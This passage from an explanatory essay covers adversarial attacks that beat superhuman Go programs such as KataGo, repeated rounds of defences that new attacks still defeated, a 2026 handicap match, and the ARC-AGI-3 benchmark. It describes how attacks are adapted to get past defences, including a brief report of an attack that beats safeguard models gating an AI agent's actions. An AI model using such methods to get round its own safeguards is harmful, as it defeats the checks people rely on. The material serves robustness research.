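- He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.
- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and then the strongest program available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was too far behind for it to matter.
- He beat JBXKata005 again after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would beat practically anyone.

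Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) quotes Pelrine as telling the newspaper that the strategy was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and that an intermediate player could use it. He distracted the program with moves in other corners while he surrounded its stones. TheArticle's *Can this be true?* quotes him as saying that a human would find the danger "quite easy to spot", even though the program missed it when the encirclement was nearly complete. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

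Headlines about a human beating AI left out that a computer had needed about a million games to find the strategy. But Pelrine learned an idea from those games that he could adapt to any position, and he had to carry it out himself. He deserves credit for his wins, just as chess players who prepare with computers do. His games are also the best evidence that the adversary had found a general weakness. If it had relied on an exact pattern of stones that made one network misplay, a person could not have learned it by watching and then used it against a different program.

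### What "superhuman" still means

Stuart Russell is a co-author of both the robot study and the KataGo paper, which calls these programs superhuman in its title. He told the Financial Times that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". He also saw the weakness as a sign of a fundamental flaw in deep learning, whose systems handle situations they met in training but fail to generalise as people do.

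The two statements are compatible if "superhuman" describes results in ordinary play. A professional who plays good, normal Go against KataGo will still lose. But a stronger belief had grown up around AlphaGo, that Go programs could not be beaten at all. Lee Sedol, quoted by Gleave, McLean and colleagues, called Go AI an "entity that cannot be defeated". The attacks disprove this belief, because an amateur who knew the trick could defeat KataGo nearly every time.

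Marcus went further than Russell. He had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go", and he took Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will cope with new circumstances. The ring is good evidence for this. A beginner learns that surrounded stones die and applies the rule to stones in any shape. KataGo had evidently learned something that gives the right answer for nearly all shapes but the wrong one for large loops. The ring is weaker evidence that KataGo understands Go less well than people do overall, since it judges most other positions better than they do.

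Gleave, McLean and colleagues acknowledge that these loops are rare in normal games. That is a fair reply to Russell and Marcus for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but it doesn't hold when an opponent wants to exploit the flaw. Suppose a dangerous loop forms by chance in one game in a thousand and KataGo always loses that game. KataGo would lose only 0.1% of its games this way, too few to show up in a normal rating. But an opponent who knows about the flaw can create a loop in almost every game, raising KataGo's losses to over 90%. The rarity of these loops in ordinary play also explains why self-play had not corrected the mistake.

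People might also show strange weaknesses if an opponent could practise a million times against a frozen copy of their mind. Nobody can run that experiment, so it is unsafe to say that humans are robust and machines are not. However, a person would probably notice the pattern after losing two or three games in the same way, whereas JBXKata005 kept building rings for Pelrine to capture.

But the objection is a weak defence of the programs. Companies distribute software as fixed copies, so attackers can often practise on it. Pelrine also needed no special access to JBXKata005 or Leela Zero, because the practice on KataGo had been enough.

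Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weaknesses, since perfect play is infeasible in a game as large as Go. They were surprised that this one was so crude and that a program with a novice's skill could exploit it. Gleave, McLean and colleagues argue that two teams finding different exploits in different programs is strong evidence against the whole AlphaZero approach. It is at least strong evidence that self-play does not reliably remove such weaknesses in Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, although they chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit.

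## Attempts to repair Go programs, and what they say about robustness elsewhere

A player can stop the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself runs out of empty points. A novice can learn this quickly, so it seemed reasonable to expect a superhuman Go program to learn it too. The usual repair is *adversarial training*, training a system on attacks, or on positions taken from them, so that it learns to resist them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), most of whom had worked on the original attack, tested two forms of adversarial training and a different kind of neural network in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

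The team wanted a program that did not make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that nobody could beat reliably without a great deal of computing power. All three defences worked well against the old adversary. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and these beat all three programs.

### Training from hand-made positions

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began the first repair in December 2022. He had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online kept finding other versions of the attack, and adding positions based on those raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Early adversarial training*, a page by the team behind the attack, calls the result partly successful. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the team retrained that adversary to win again, and one version won 47%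 of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks, which had trained on such positions for a year or more. The original adversary's win rate against them had fallen to 0%. Retraining the adversary raised its win rate to 92% with little change in strategy, and took 8% as much computing as the defence. Deeper search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. A retrained cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and in 27% at 65,536.

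A second adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. The team trained it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, so that it would be more likely to find something new. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is superhuman at about 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

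The team named this the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo would normally take one stone back immediately, but Go's *superko* rule forbids repeating an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that recapturing would do that. A group of the adversary's stones that should have died then survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule applied. His best guess was that similar shapes are fairly common in real games and almost always harmless, so the network had not learned the rare case where the rule changes the result.

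In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

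That last attack took little compute because it built on earlier ones. Retraining the adversary took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is the work that one graphics chip does in a day), or about 0.7% of the 41,511 that had gone into KataGo by then. Including all the earlier attack training, the adversary took 9% as much compute as KataGo. The team stopped while the adversary was still improving because games against deeper search were starting to take a lot of compute.

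Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten several programs with the original trick, also tried to copy the new attacks by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, records mixed results:

- He beat KataGo with the gift attack when it played without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits.
- He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the December cyclic attack at 512 visits.
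- He won with the bigger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

All three wins came against the December 2023 network. The bigger ring was therefore easier for a person to use than the attack Wu's training had already dealt with.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that people have already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues tried to generate attacks automatically, starting from the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten.

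1. They trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. These games made up 18% of the total, and the rest were ordinary self-play, so that KataGo would keep its general skill.
2. When KataGo's results stopped improving, they froze it and retrained the adversary to beat it.
3. They repeated this for nine rounds.

Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, which DeepMind kept resetting, this adversary always built on its previous attack.

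In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous round's adversary, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it seldom reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go very badly apart from their one attack.

The adversary kept changing the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. A human who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. After the ninth defence, the final adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

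That adversary had trained against every intermediate version of KataGo, which a real attacker would probably not have. To see what an outsider could do, the team trained a new adversary against only the finished program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using just under 5% as much computing as the defender. It also captures a ring, in a position where many of its own stones are open to immediate capture. KataGo could prevent this by capturing one of those stones, but it fills one of its own last empty points instead. Another new adversary, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% of games at 512 visits.

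The 5% figure understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defence, because most of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days had gone into learning ordinary Go before the defence began. The defence added about 6,600 GPU-days, nearly all of it spent on producing attacks to train against. The fresh adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are about a fifth of that, which is still an advantage for the attacker, but a much smaller one.

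KataGo also lost some strength in ordinary play. The original 2022 network beat the nine-round version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, though the team estimated that both were far stronger than any human.

### A vision transformer

KataGo has traditionally used a *convolutional* network, as have most other strong Go programs. In each layer, information about a point on the board reaches only nearby points, so connecting the far sides of a large ring takes many layers. A *transformer* can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might evaluate rings better.

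Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images. It learned entirely by playing against itself, using 563 GPU-days of computing. They estimated that it was about as strong as the best human players with 32,768 visits, and slightly stronger with 65,536. It was weaker than a convolutional program given the same amount of computing per move.

The program also won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, the team's page on the experiment, the program lost the other game to Ryan Li after a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. It won the rematch, in which Li had agreed to avoid that opening.

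The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. Although the retraining alone took 73% as much computing as the transformer's whole training, the attack showed that a strong program without convolutions could have the same weakness.

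More training made the transformer stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. It had only 16 layers, and a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues doubted that a few more layers would help, because the program also lost to the attack on 13-by-13 boards, where there is less distance to cover.

Ju, Wu (a different Wu) and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result by mixing the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained a convolutional network and a hybrid on the same million human games, then had each play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. Over 720 games, the convolutional network lost 70.44% and the hybrid 23.91%. But they did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and KataGo had lost no games to the original adversary before retraining the adversary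 made the attack work again.

The table gives the main results of the new attacks on all three defences. The last column includes the adversary's earlier training as well as its retraining.

| Defended program | New attack | Attack's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
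| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary that passes first | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

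### Where the defences made attacks harder

*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for a general audience, says that new attacks took more computing to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The difference is clearest when KataGo searches deeply. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The two fresh adversaries took 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days and won only 4% and 5% of games against the nine-round defender at that setting. With less search, the defence did not slow the attack. The first fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

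Both fresh adversaries had stopped improving, which might mean the defence holds against deep search. But the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The final adversary of the nine-round series won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, so such strategies exist. An outsider would have to find one without using that adversary, and nobody knows how much computing that would take.

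Tseng and colleagues also compared how much extra search helped a program against an adversary and against a copy of itself. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves. Search corrected the gift mistake fairly well, perhaps because that trap is only two or three moves deep.

Some flaws seem to have stayed fixed. The transformer lost its game against Li because of a corner opening that also troubled KataGo until Wu added hand-made positions for it. Members of the attack team wrote in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, that nobody could use this flaw to beat top programs consistently any more. The same kind of repair may have worked so much better here because an opening in one corner has far fewer variations than a ring that can go almost anywhere on the board.

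### Why the networks misjudge rings

In the same discussion, Wu explained that a network has to count a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to it, to tell whether the group is in danger. A convolutional network can only do this by passing information from neighbour to neighbour, so Wu suspects that it learns to keep a running total, adding each stone's liberties to the count from the stone before.

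This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total can come back around and include the same liberties twice. The network might then count ten liberties for a ring that has five, and judge it safe when it is close to capture. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

It would also gain little from learning it. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple rule is right more than 99.9% of the time.

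Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring but kept its other important features, the error went away. KataGo's predictions for many ring positions also changed dramatically within two months of those positions being added to its training. He was over 70% confident that convolutions and a shortage of examples were the main reasons, though he was less sure of the details. He had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

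The vision transformer result counts against the half of Wu's explanation that concerns convolutions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutions were not the cause, and suggested that self-play was. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits gains little from exploring, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. Self-play also helps explain the other half of Wu's account, because two copies of the same program will seldom steer each other into building rings.

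However, the results of Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play isn't essential either. Their convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged rings. It was much smaller than KataGo's, so some of its losses may reflect weaker play. But strong human players rarely build large rings, so their games would also include few examples of them. The hybrid did much better after training on the same games, which suggests that a network's design still matters. A shortage of examples is the only cause that fits all these results.

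Training on rings did not fix the problem, according to Wu, because rings come in an enormous number of varieties. They differ in size, in how many liberties they and the surrounding groups have, and in whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided. Normal self-play covers the ordinary versions of these fights well, but too little of what KataGo learns from them transfers to rings, so an adversary needs to find only one variety that the training missed.

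In the nine-round experiment, KataGo kept beating all the earlier adversaries but could not apply what it had learned to the next variety. Another commenter expected it to forget earlier lessons, so that it might learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in the next, and continue around the board indefinitely without learning the general rule. KataGo probably avoided this forgetting because its training data still included games from every previous round.

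Tseng and colleagues still see some hope of solving the problem. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect against nearly all of them. In their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so the obvious place to start is finding attacks faster. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

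### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training log, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the project began switching self-play to them in late August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these transformers, or of any other Go network from 2025 or 2026, against newly trained adversaries. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released a larger and stronger network that month, but the researchers left it out because supporting it would have required extra work on their software.

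The new transformers could well be more robust than the one Tseng and colleagues built. They come from a far longer training run, which has included ring positions since 2022. But KataGo's ratings can't show whether they are, because the ratings come only from games between its own networks, none of which was trained to exploit another. Wins against the old adversaries would also be weak evidence, since the May 2024 network beat them too.

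### Does the failure carry over to other AI systems?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be a favourable setting for building a robust system. Go programs are far better than humans in ordinary play, while many other AI systems struggle to match people. An attacker can only make legal moves, which leaves fewer options than being able to submit any image or text. Resisting attacks shouldn't conflict with playing well, because perfect play would do both. The team also knew exactly which attack they wanted to stop. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended real-world uses.

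Go was less favourable to the defender in other ways. The attackers could practise on a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and update the model. The model can also refuse a request or pass it to a person, whereas KataGo has to make a move. Although perfect play involves no trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength, the nine-round defender lost some ordinary strength.

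The experiments are strong evidence against the belief that a system will stop making crude mistakes once it is skilled enough. KataGo was already far above human level, and deliberately training it on the mistake still left versions of the mistake that an amateur could exploit. The experiments are weaker evidence about how often other systems will fail, because those systems learn from different data and face different attackers, so researchers have to attack those systems to find out.

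*One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) found a very similar result when it tested models that decide whether an AI agent may go ahead with an action. One defence stopped the original attack completely. The researchers then adapted the attack to that defence, and the new version succeeded every time against four of the five models and 55.7% of the time against the fifth. As with KataGo, a perfect score against a known attack was a poor guide to performance against the next one. But this was one defence for one kind of safeguard, so the result doesn't show how well safeguards work in general.

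*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) looked for mistakes that occur without an attacker. It asked six large language models to evaluate chess positions without pawns, then rotated the positions 180 degrees and asked again. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so the rotation should not change who is ahead. Even the most consistent model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs. When the models gave no evaluation of a rotated position, it was mostly because they wrongly declared it illegal.

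This is a clear failure to treat equivalent positions alike, but it doesn't test the argument from Go very well. That argument is about systems already excellent at a task, and general-purpose language models were not excellent at judging chess positions in 2025. Some of the inconsistency may just come from weak chess skill, which better models would correct.

Neither study shows whether larger language models resist attacks better than smaller ones. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same budget against models of several sizes and let it adapt to each. A larger model that blocks every old attack may have learned to resist attacks in general, or its training may have included those attacks.

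## The 2026 handicap match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone head start in every game, which several headlines left out. This omission made AI look weaker than it was, whereas leaving out the match conditions for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had made it look stronger.

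### What two stones are worth

Go players even out a difference in strength by letting the weaker side place extra stones. In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White moves. White also gives up most of the usual compensation for moving second, so KataGo, playing White, got half a point instead of about 7.5.

In *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Lantz that the handicap puts Black about 18 points ahead. Lantz calls this "only a slight advantage" because it amounts to roughly one extra move. But Morse says a one-point mistake is almost severe at Shin's level, so 18 points is a lot to win back.

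Shin started the last game with a 99% chance of winning, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Percentages like this normally come from Go programs and assume that both sides will play equally well. Professionals do far worse against a program than these percentages suggest. FineArt, a strong Chinese program, often gives professionals two stones in casual online games, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of the time.

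Shin also had much more time, with five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) report on the first game. It is unclear which KataGo network the organisers used, but it was probably a convolutional one, because the match ended eight days before the first official KataGo release to support transformers.

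### The three games

Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. KataGo made such an unusual opening move that he wanted to ask for a restart, and he said afterwards that it had wiped out all his preparation. He avoided fighting, but his lead slowly shrank. A slight error at move 90 meant he had to kill a group of White stones in the centre. He failed, and resigned after KataGo destroyed his stones in the lower left. The rules allowed him to resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

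Two days later he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. He began with the "flying knife", a long sequence of moves that fills much of one corner. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he wanted to leave less of the board open, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. Even professionals often go wrong in this sequence, but Morse says that Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying KataGo. The program regained ground in the middle of the game, and Shin thought for a while that he would lose.

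Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. Both sides mostly competed for territory, as he had planned, with little fighting. At move 80 he attacked, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, and turned it into territory. He received 250 million won and a car, so he had far more reason to play seriously than professionals do in casual games against FineArt.

### How Shin's strategy differed from an adversarial attack

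Morse said KataGo's known weakness in judging rings of stones was "not at all" part of how Shin won. People discussing the match on forums didn't think Shin had used it either. Morse also said that exploiting the weakness no longer works because KataGo has trained on those positions. That is probably true of the known versions of the trick, but researchers found new versions after each repair they tested.

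The two-stone handicap also suggests that Shin played normal Go. Kellin Pelrine used the ring attack to beat a customised KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, so a player relying on that attack would hardly need a handicap.

Shin took advantage of KataGo's style. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that AI is "too perfect" and won't gamble even when it is behind. KataGo normally chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply about as well as it would. When it is far behind a weaker player, it would do better to set difficult problems, including some that lose points against the best reply, because the player may not find that reply.

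KataGo has a handicap mode, which it learned from games in which one side searched more deeply than the other. These games taught the stronger side what a weaker opponent fails to punish. Morse believed the organisers had turned this mode down for the match. He was less sure about the first game, because KataGo's strange opening move looked like one the mode would produce.

If he was right, the match understates what KataGo can do in handicap games. One forum commenter pointed to chess, where grandmasters used to easily beat ordinary engines that started without a knight, but now lose to a network trained specifically for such games. Something similar could happen in Go. Morse said the sponsors plan to hold the match every year, and next time they may use the full handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

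### Why the result surprised people

Before the match, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap, people in the Go world did not expect Shin to win it and thought that even one win would be a success. Some forum commenters were surprised because they had believed KataGo was much further ahead. One of them set out the puzzle using comparisons between programs:

- Rating estimates put Shin about level with the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.
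- AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0.
- KataGo's creator thought as early as 2020 that KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

The rating comparisons imply that KataGo should beat Shin practically every time in an even game. Two stones could still make up the difference, because a win rate doesn't show how many points one side gains on the other. The comparisons are also shaky, since ratings based on games between programs don't transfer reliably to games against people.

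Suppose KataGo's gain on Shin over a game follows a bell curve with an average of 14 points, and about two-thirds of games fall within 8 points of that average. KataGo would then win about 96% of games played without a handicap, but only about 29% if Shin started 18.5 points ahead. The 8-point spread is a guess, but the example shows how a modest advantage in points can make games without a handicap nearly hopeless for Shin and handicap games close.

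This also fits the ratings fairly well, since winning 96% of games corresponds to a lead of about 550 Elo points. A forum commenter guessed that KataGo was 400 to 600 points ahead of Shin, and the researchers behind the ring attack had estimated that a 2022 KataGo network using 512 visits was more than 600 points ahead of the top-ranked human.

Other commenters blamed the 20-second limit. Another replied that KataGo could still examine over 100,000 possibilities per move on such hardware, far more than it needs to be superhuman. If that figure is about right, the limit probably weakened KataGo a little, but not enough to explain its two losses.

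### What three games can establish

Three games are enough to cast doubt on the idea that Shin, like other professionals, has only a 10% chance of beating a top program at two stones. A player with that chance would win exactly two of three games 2.7% of the time, while a player with a 50% chance would do so 37.5% of the time, or about 14 times as often.

Three games are too few to estimate Shin's chance of winning precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for two wins in three games runs from 9% to 99%. Live in the Future suggests that a proper test would need 30 games, but even 20 wins in 30 would leave an interval of 47% to 83%. Shin also changed his approach after losing the first game, so the games were not identical trials.

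The winning margins contain more information than the score. If Shin started 18.5 points ahead, the number of points he lost along the way was:

- Game 2: 18.5 − 4.5 = 14
- Game 3: 18.5 − 11.5 = 7

Morse pointed out that 7 points is about what White normally gets for moving second, but called it "absurd" to conclude that Shin could have kept the third game close without an extra stone, just by moving first and giving no compensation. Shin's lead let him give up points on purpose to keep the position simple, and KataGo, perhaps with its handicap mode turned down, did little to stop him. In an even game he could not keep avoiding fights, and he would probably lose more points in them.

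The best estimate from the match is therefore that KataGo is about two stones stronger than Shin when it has 20 seconds a move and he has five hours. The gap is probably wider for other people, because Shin is well ahead of the next-best human players. It is probably also wider in faster games. At a test event in April 2026, professionals took three to six stones against an AI, with five minutes each before overtime. According to xela (2026) in *Code Name*, a Go forum thread, the humans won four of the seven games. They lost the three-stone game on time, won the four-stone game, won one of three games at five stones, and won both games at six.

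Before that event, xela had expected a professional to need about three or four stones, so Shin did better with two than many people would have predicted. He is also an unusual opponent for KataGo because he has studied with AI for years. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, his moves match AI recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Go programs have helped raise the human standard that people use to measure them.

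KataGo may also be close to perfect play. Morse thinks a perfect player would beat it by less than the value of one stone, about 14 points, because the top programs can barely beat one another. But programs that learn in similar ways can share mistakes, as they did with rings of stones, so close results between them are weak evidence of near-perfect play.

### The headlines

PC Gamer's September article *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap in its headline or opening, and the opening calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had already beaten it without a handicap. His wins relied on a flaw that a computer had found, so it is fair to treat Shin's differently, but the accurate claim would then be that Shin was the first to win an official match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

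Korean headlines differed in whether they mentioned the two-stone handicap. After Shin won the second game, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (서울신문 [Seoul Shinmun], 2026) said in its headline that he was the first human to break through KataGo's "wall", and mentioned the two stones only in the summary underneath. When he lost the first game, *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (이데일리, 2026) had included them in the headline, where they made the defeat more striking. But some papers also mentioned the handicap when it made the news less dramatic. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) included the two stones in its headline and described the win as the first against KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap.

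The match included no even games, so it gave people who already believed that KataGo would beat Shin on even terms no reason to change their minds. Shin himself said afterward that it was "impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point". Someone who saw only the less careful headlines might still decide that humans had caught up at Go, or that AI had been overrated in 2016.

Treating the result as a sign that AI in general was slowing down would be an even bigger mistake. KataGo is an open-source project that relies partly on computing power donated by volunteers, and it played Shin on four consumer graphics cards. Its largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading language models. KataGo would have played the same way in Seoul whether or not general AI was close, so the result should barely change anyone's forecast of when general AI will arrive.

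## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that general AI had arrived

KataGo can play only Go, and AlphaStar could play only StarCraft II. People can usually learn an unfamiliar game by trying things and watching what happens, so a test of that ability should be better evidence about general AI than a match at one famous game. ARC-AGI-3 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or general AI), which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The best models scored under 1% at launch. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought general AI was here.

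### What a model sees and does

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 possible colours. It replies with one action (one of up to five keys, a click on a square or an undo) and then gets a new grid showing the effect. The game does not change while the model is choosing an action. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but leaves out what the keys do, which squares form objects and what counts as winning.

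The designers kept letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and things fall. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder, and most work differently from the public ones, so studying the public games should help little. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for a yearly contest.

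### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. For each level it finishes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The test counts only actions that affect the game and sets no limit on how long a model can think between them. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for that level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the test ends its attempt at that point. Taking fewer actions than the human figure earns slightly more than 100%, which can make up for less efficient play on other levels of the same game.

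Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The total score is the average over all the games.

Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions can make progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finishes every level but needs four times as many actions as people scores about 6%. If its successor halves the number of actions, the score rises to 25%, and if the next model halves it again, the score reaches 100%.

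The human figure comes from paid members of the public who had never seen the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it left out anyone who didn't finish, ranked the rest by number of actions, and took the middle count, or the higher of the middle two.

The foundation's slogan that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%. A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen a way of counting that gave the result it wanted. The 100% figure does overstate how well a typical person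 does, but 48% is still about a hundred times what the best model scored at launch, so the way of counting can't explain most of the gap.

### What its makers said success would prove

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, but said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while most real tasks are messier. On this view, a high score removes only one objection to a claim of general AI, though a low score would be strong evidence against it.

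ARC Prize's publicity made this easy to miss. When ARC Prize released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt" (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). Someone who accepts that a gap on these games proves AGI has not arrived will probably also make the natural mistake of taking the closing of the gap as proof that it has.

### From under 1% to the human level in six months

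Two earlier versions of the test used static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Scores on the 2019 version took four years to rise from 0% to 5%, according to its designer, François Chollet, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024 (Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

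ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for AI models for less than six months. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra followed at the beginning of September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization was wrong to expect action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It had reasoned that even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or, once they understand it, to finish it about as efficiently as people. With the better of its two setups, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about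 half as many on average.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Why one model got two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Language models need one because they retain nothing between requests. Each time the model chooses a move, the harness sends it a record of the game so far, and the model has no access to anything that record omits. Reasoning models also write private reasoning before they answer, which the harness may keep or discard.

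In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play these games. It found two causes in ARC Prize's harness:

- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.
- When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, and Sol gradually lost sight of its early experiments.

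OpenAI then ran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

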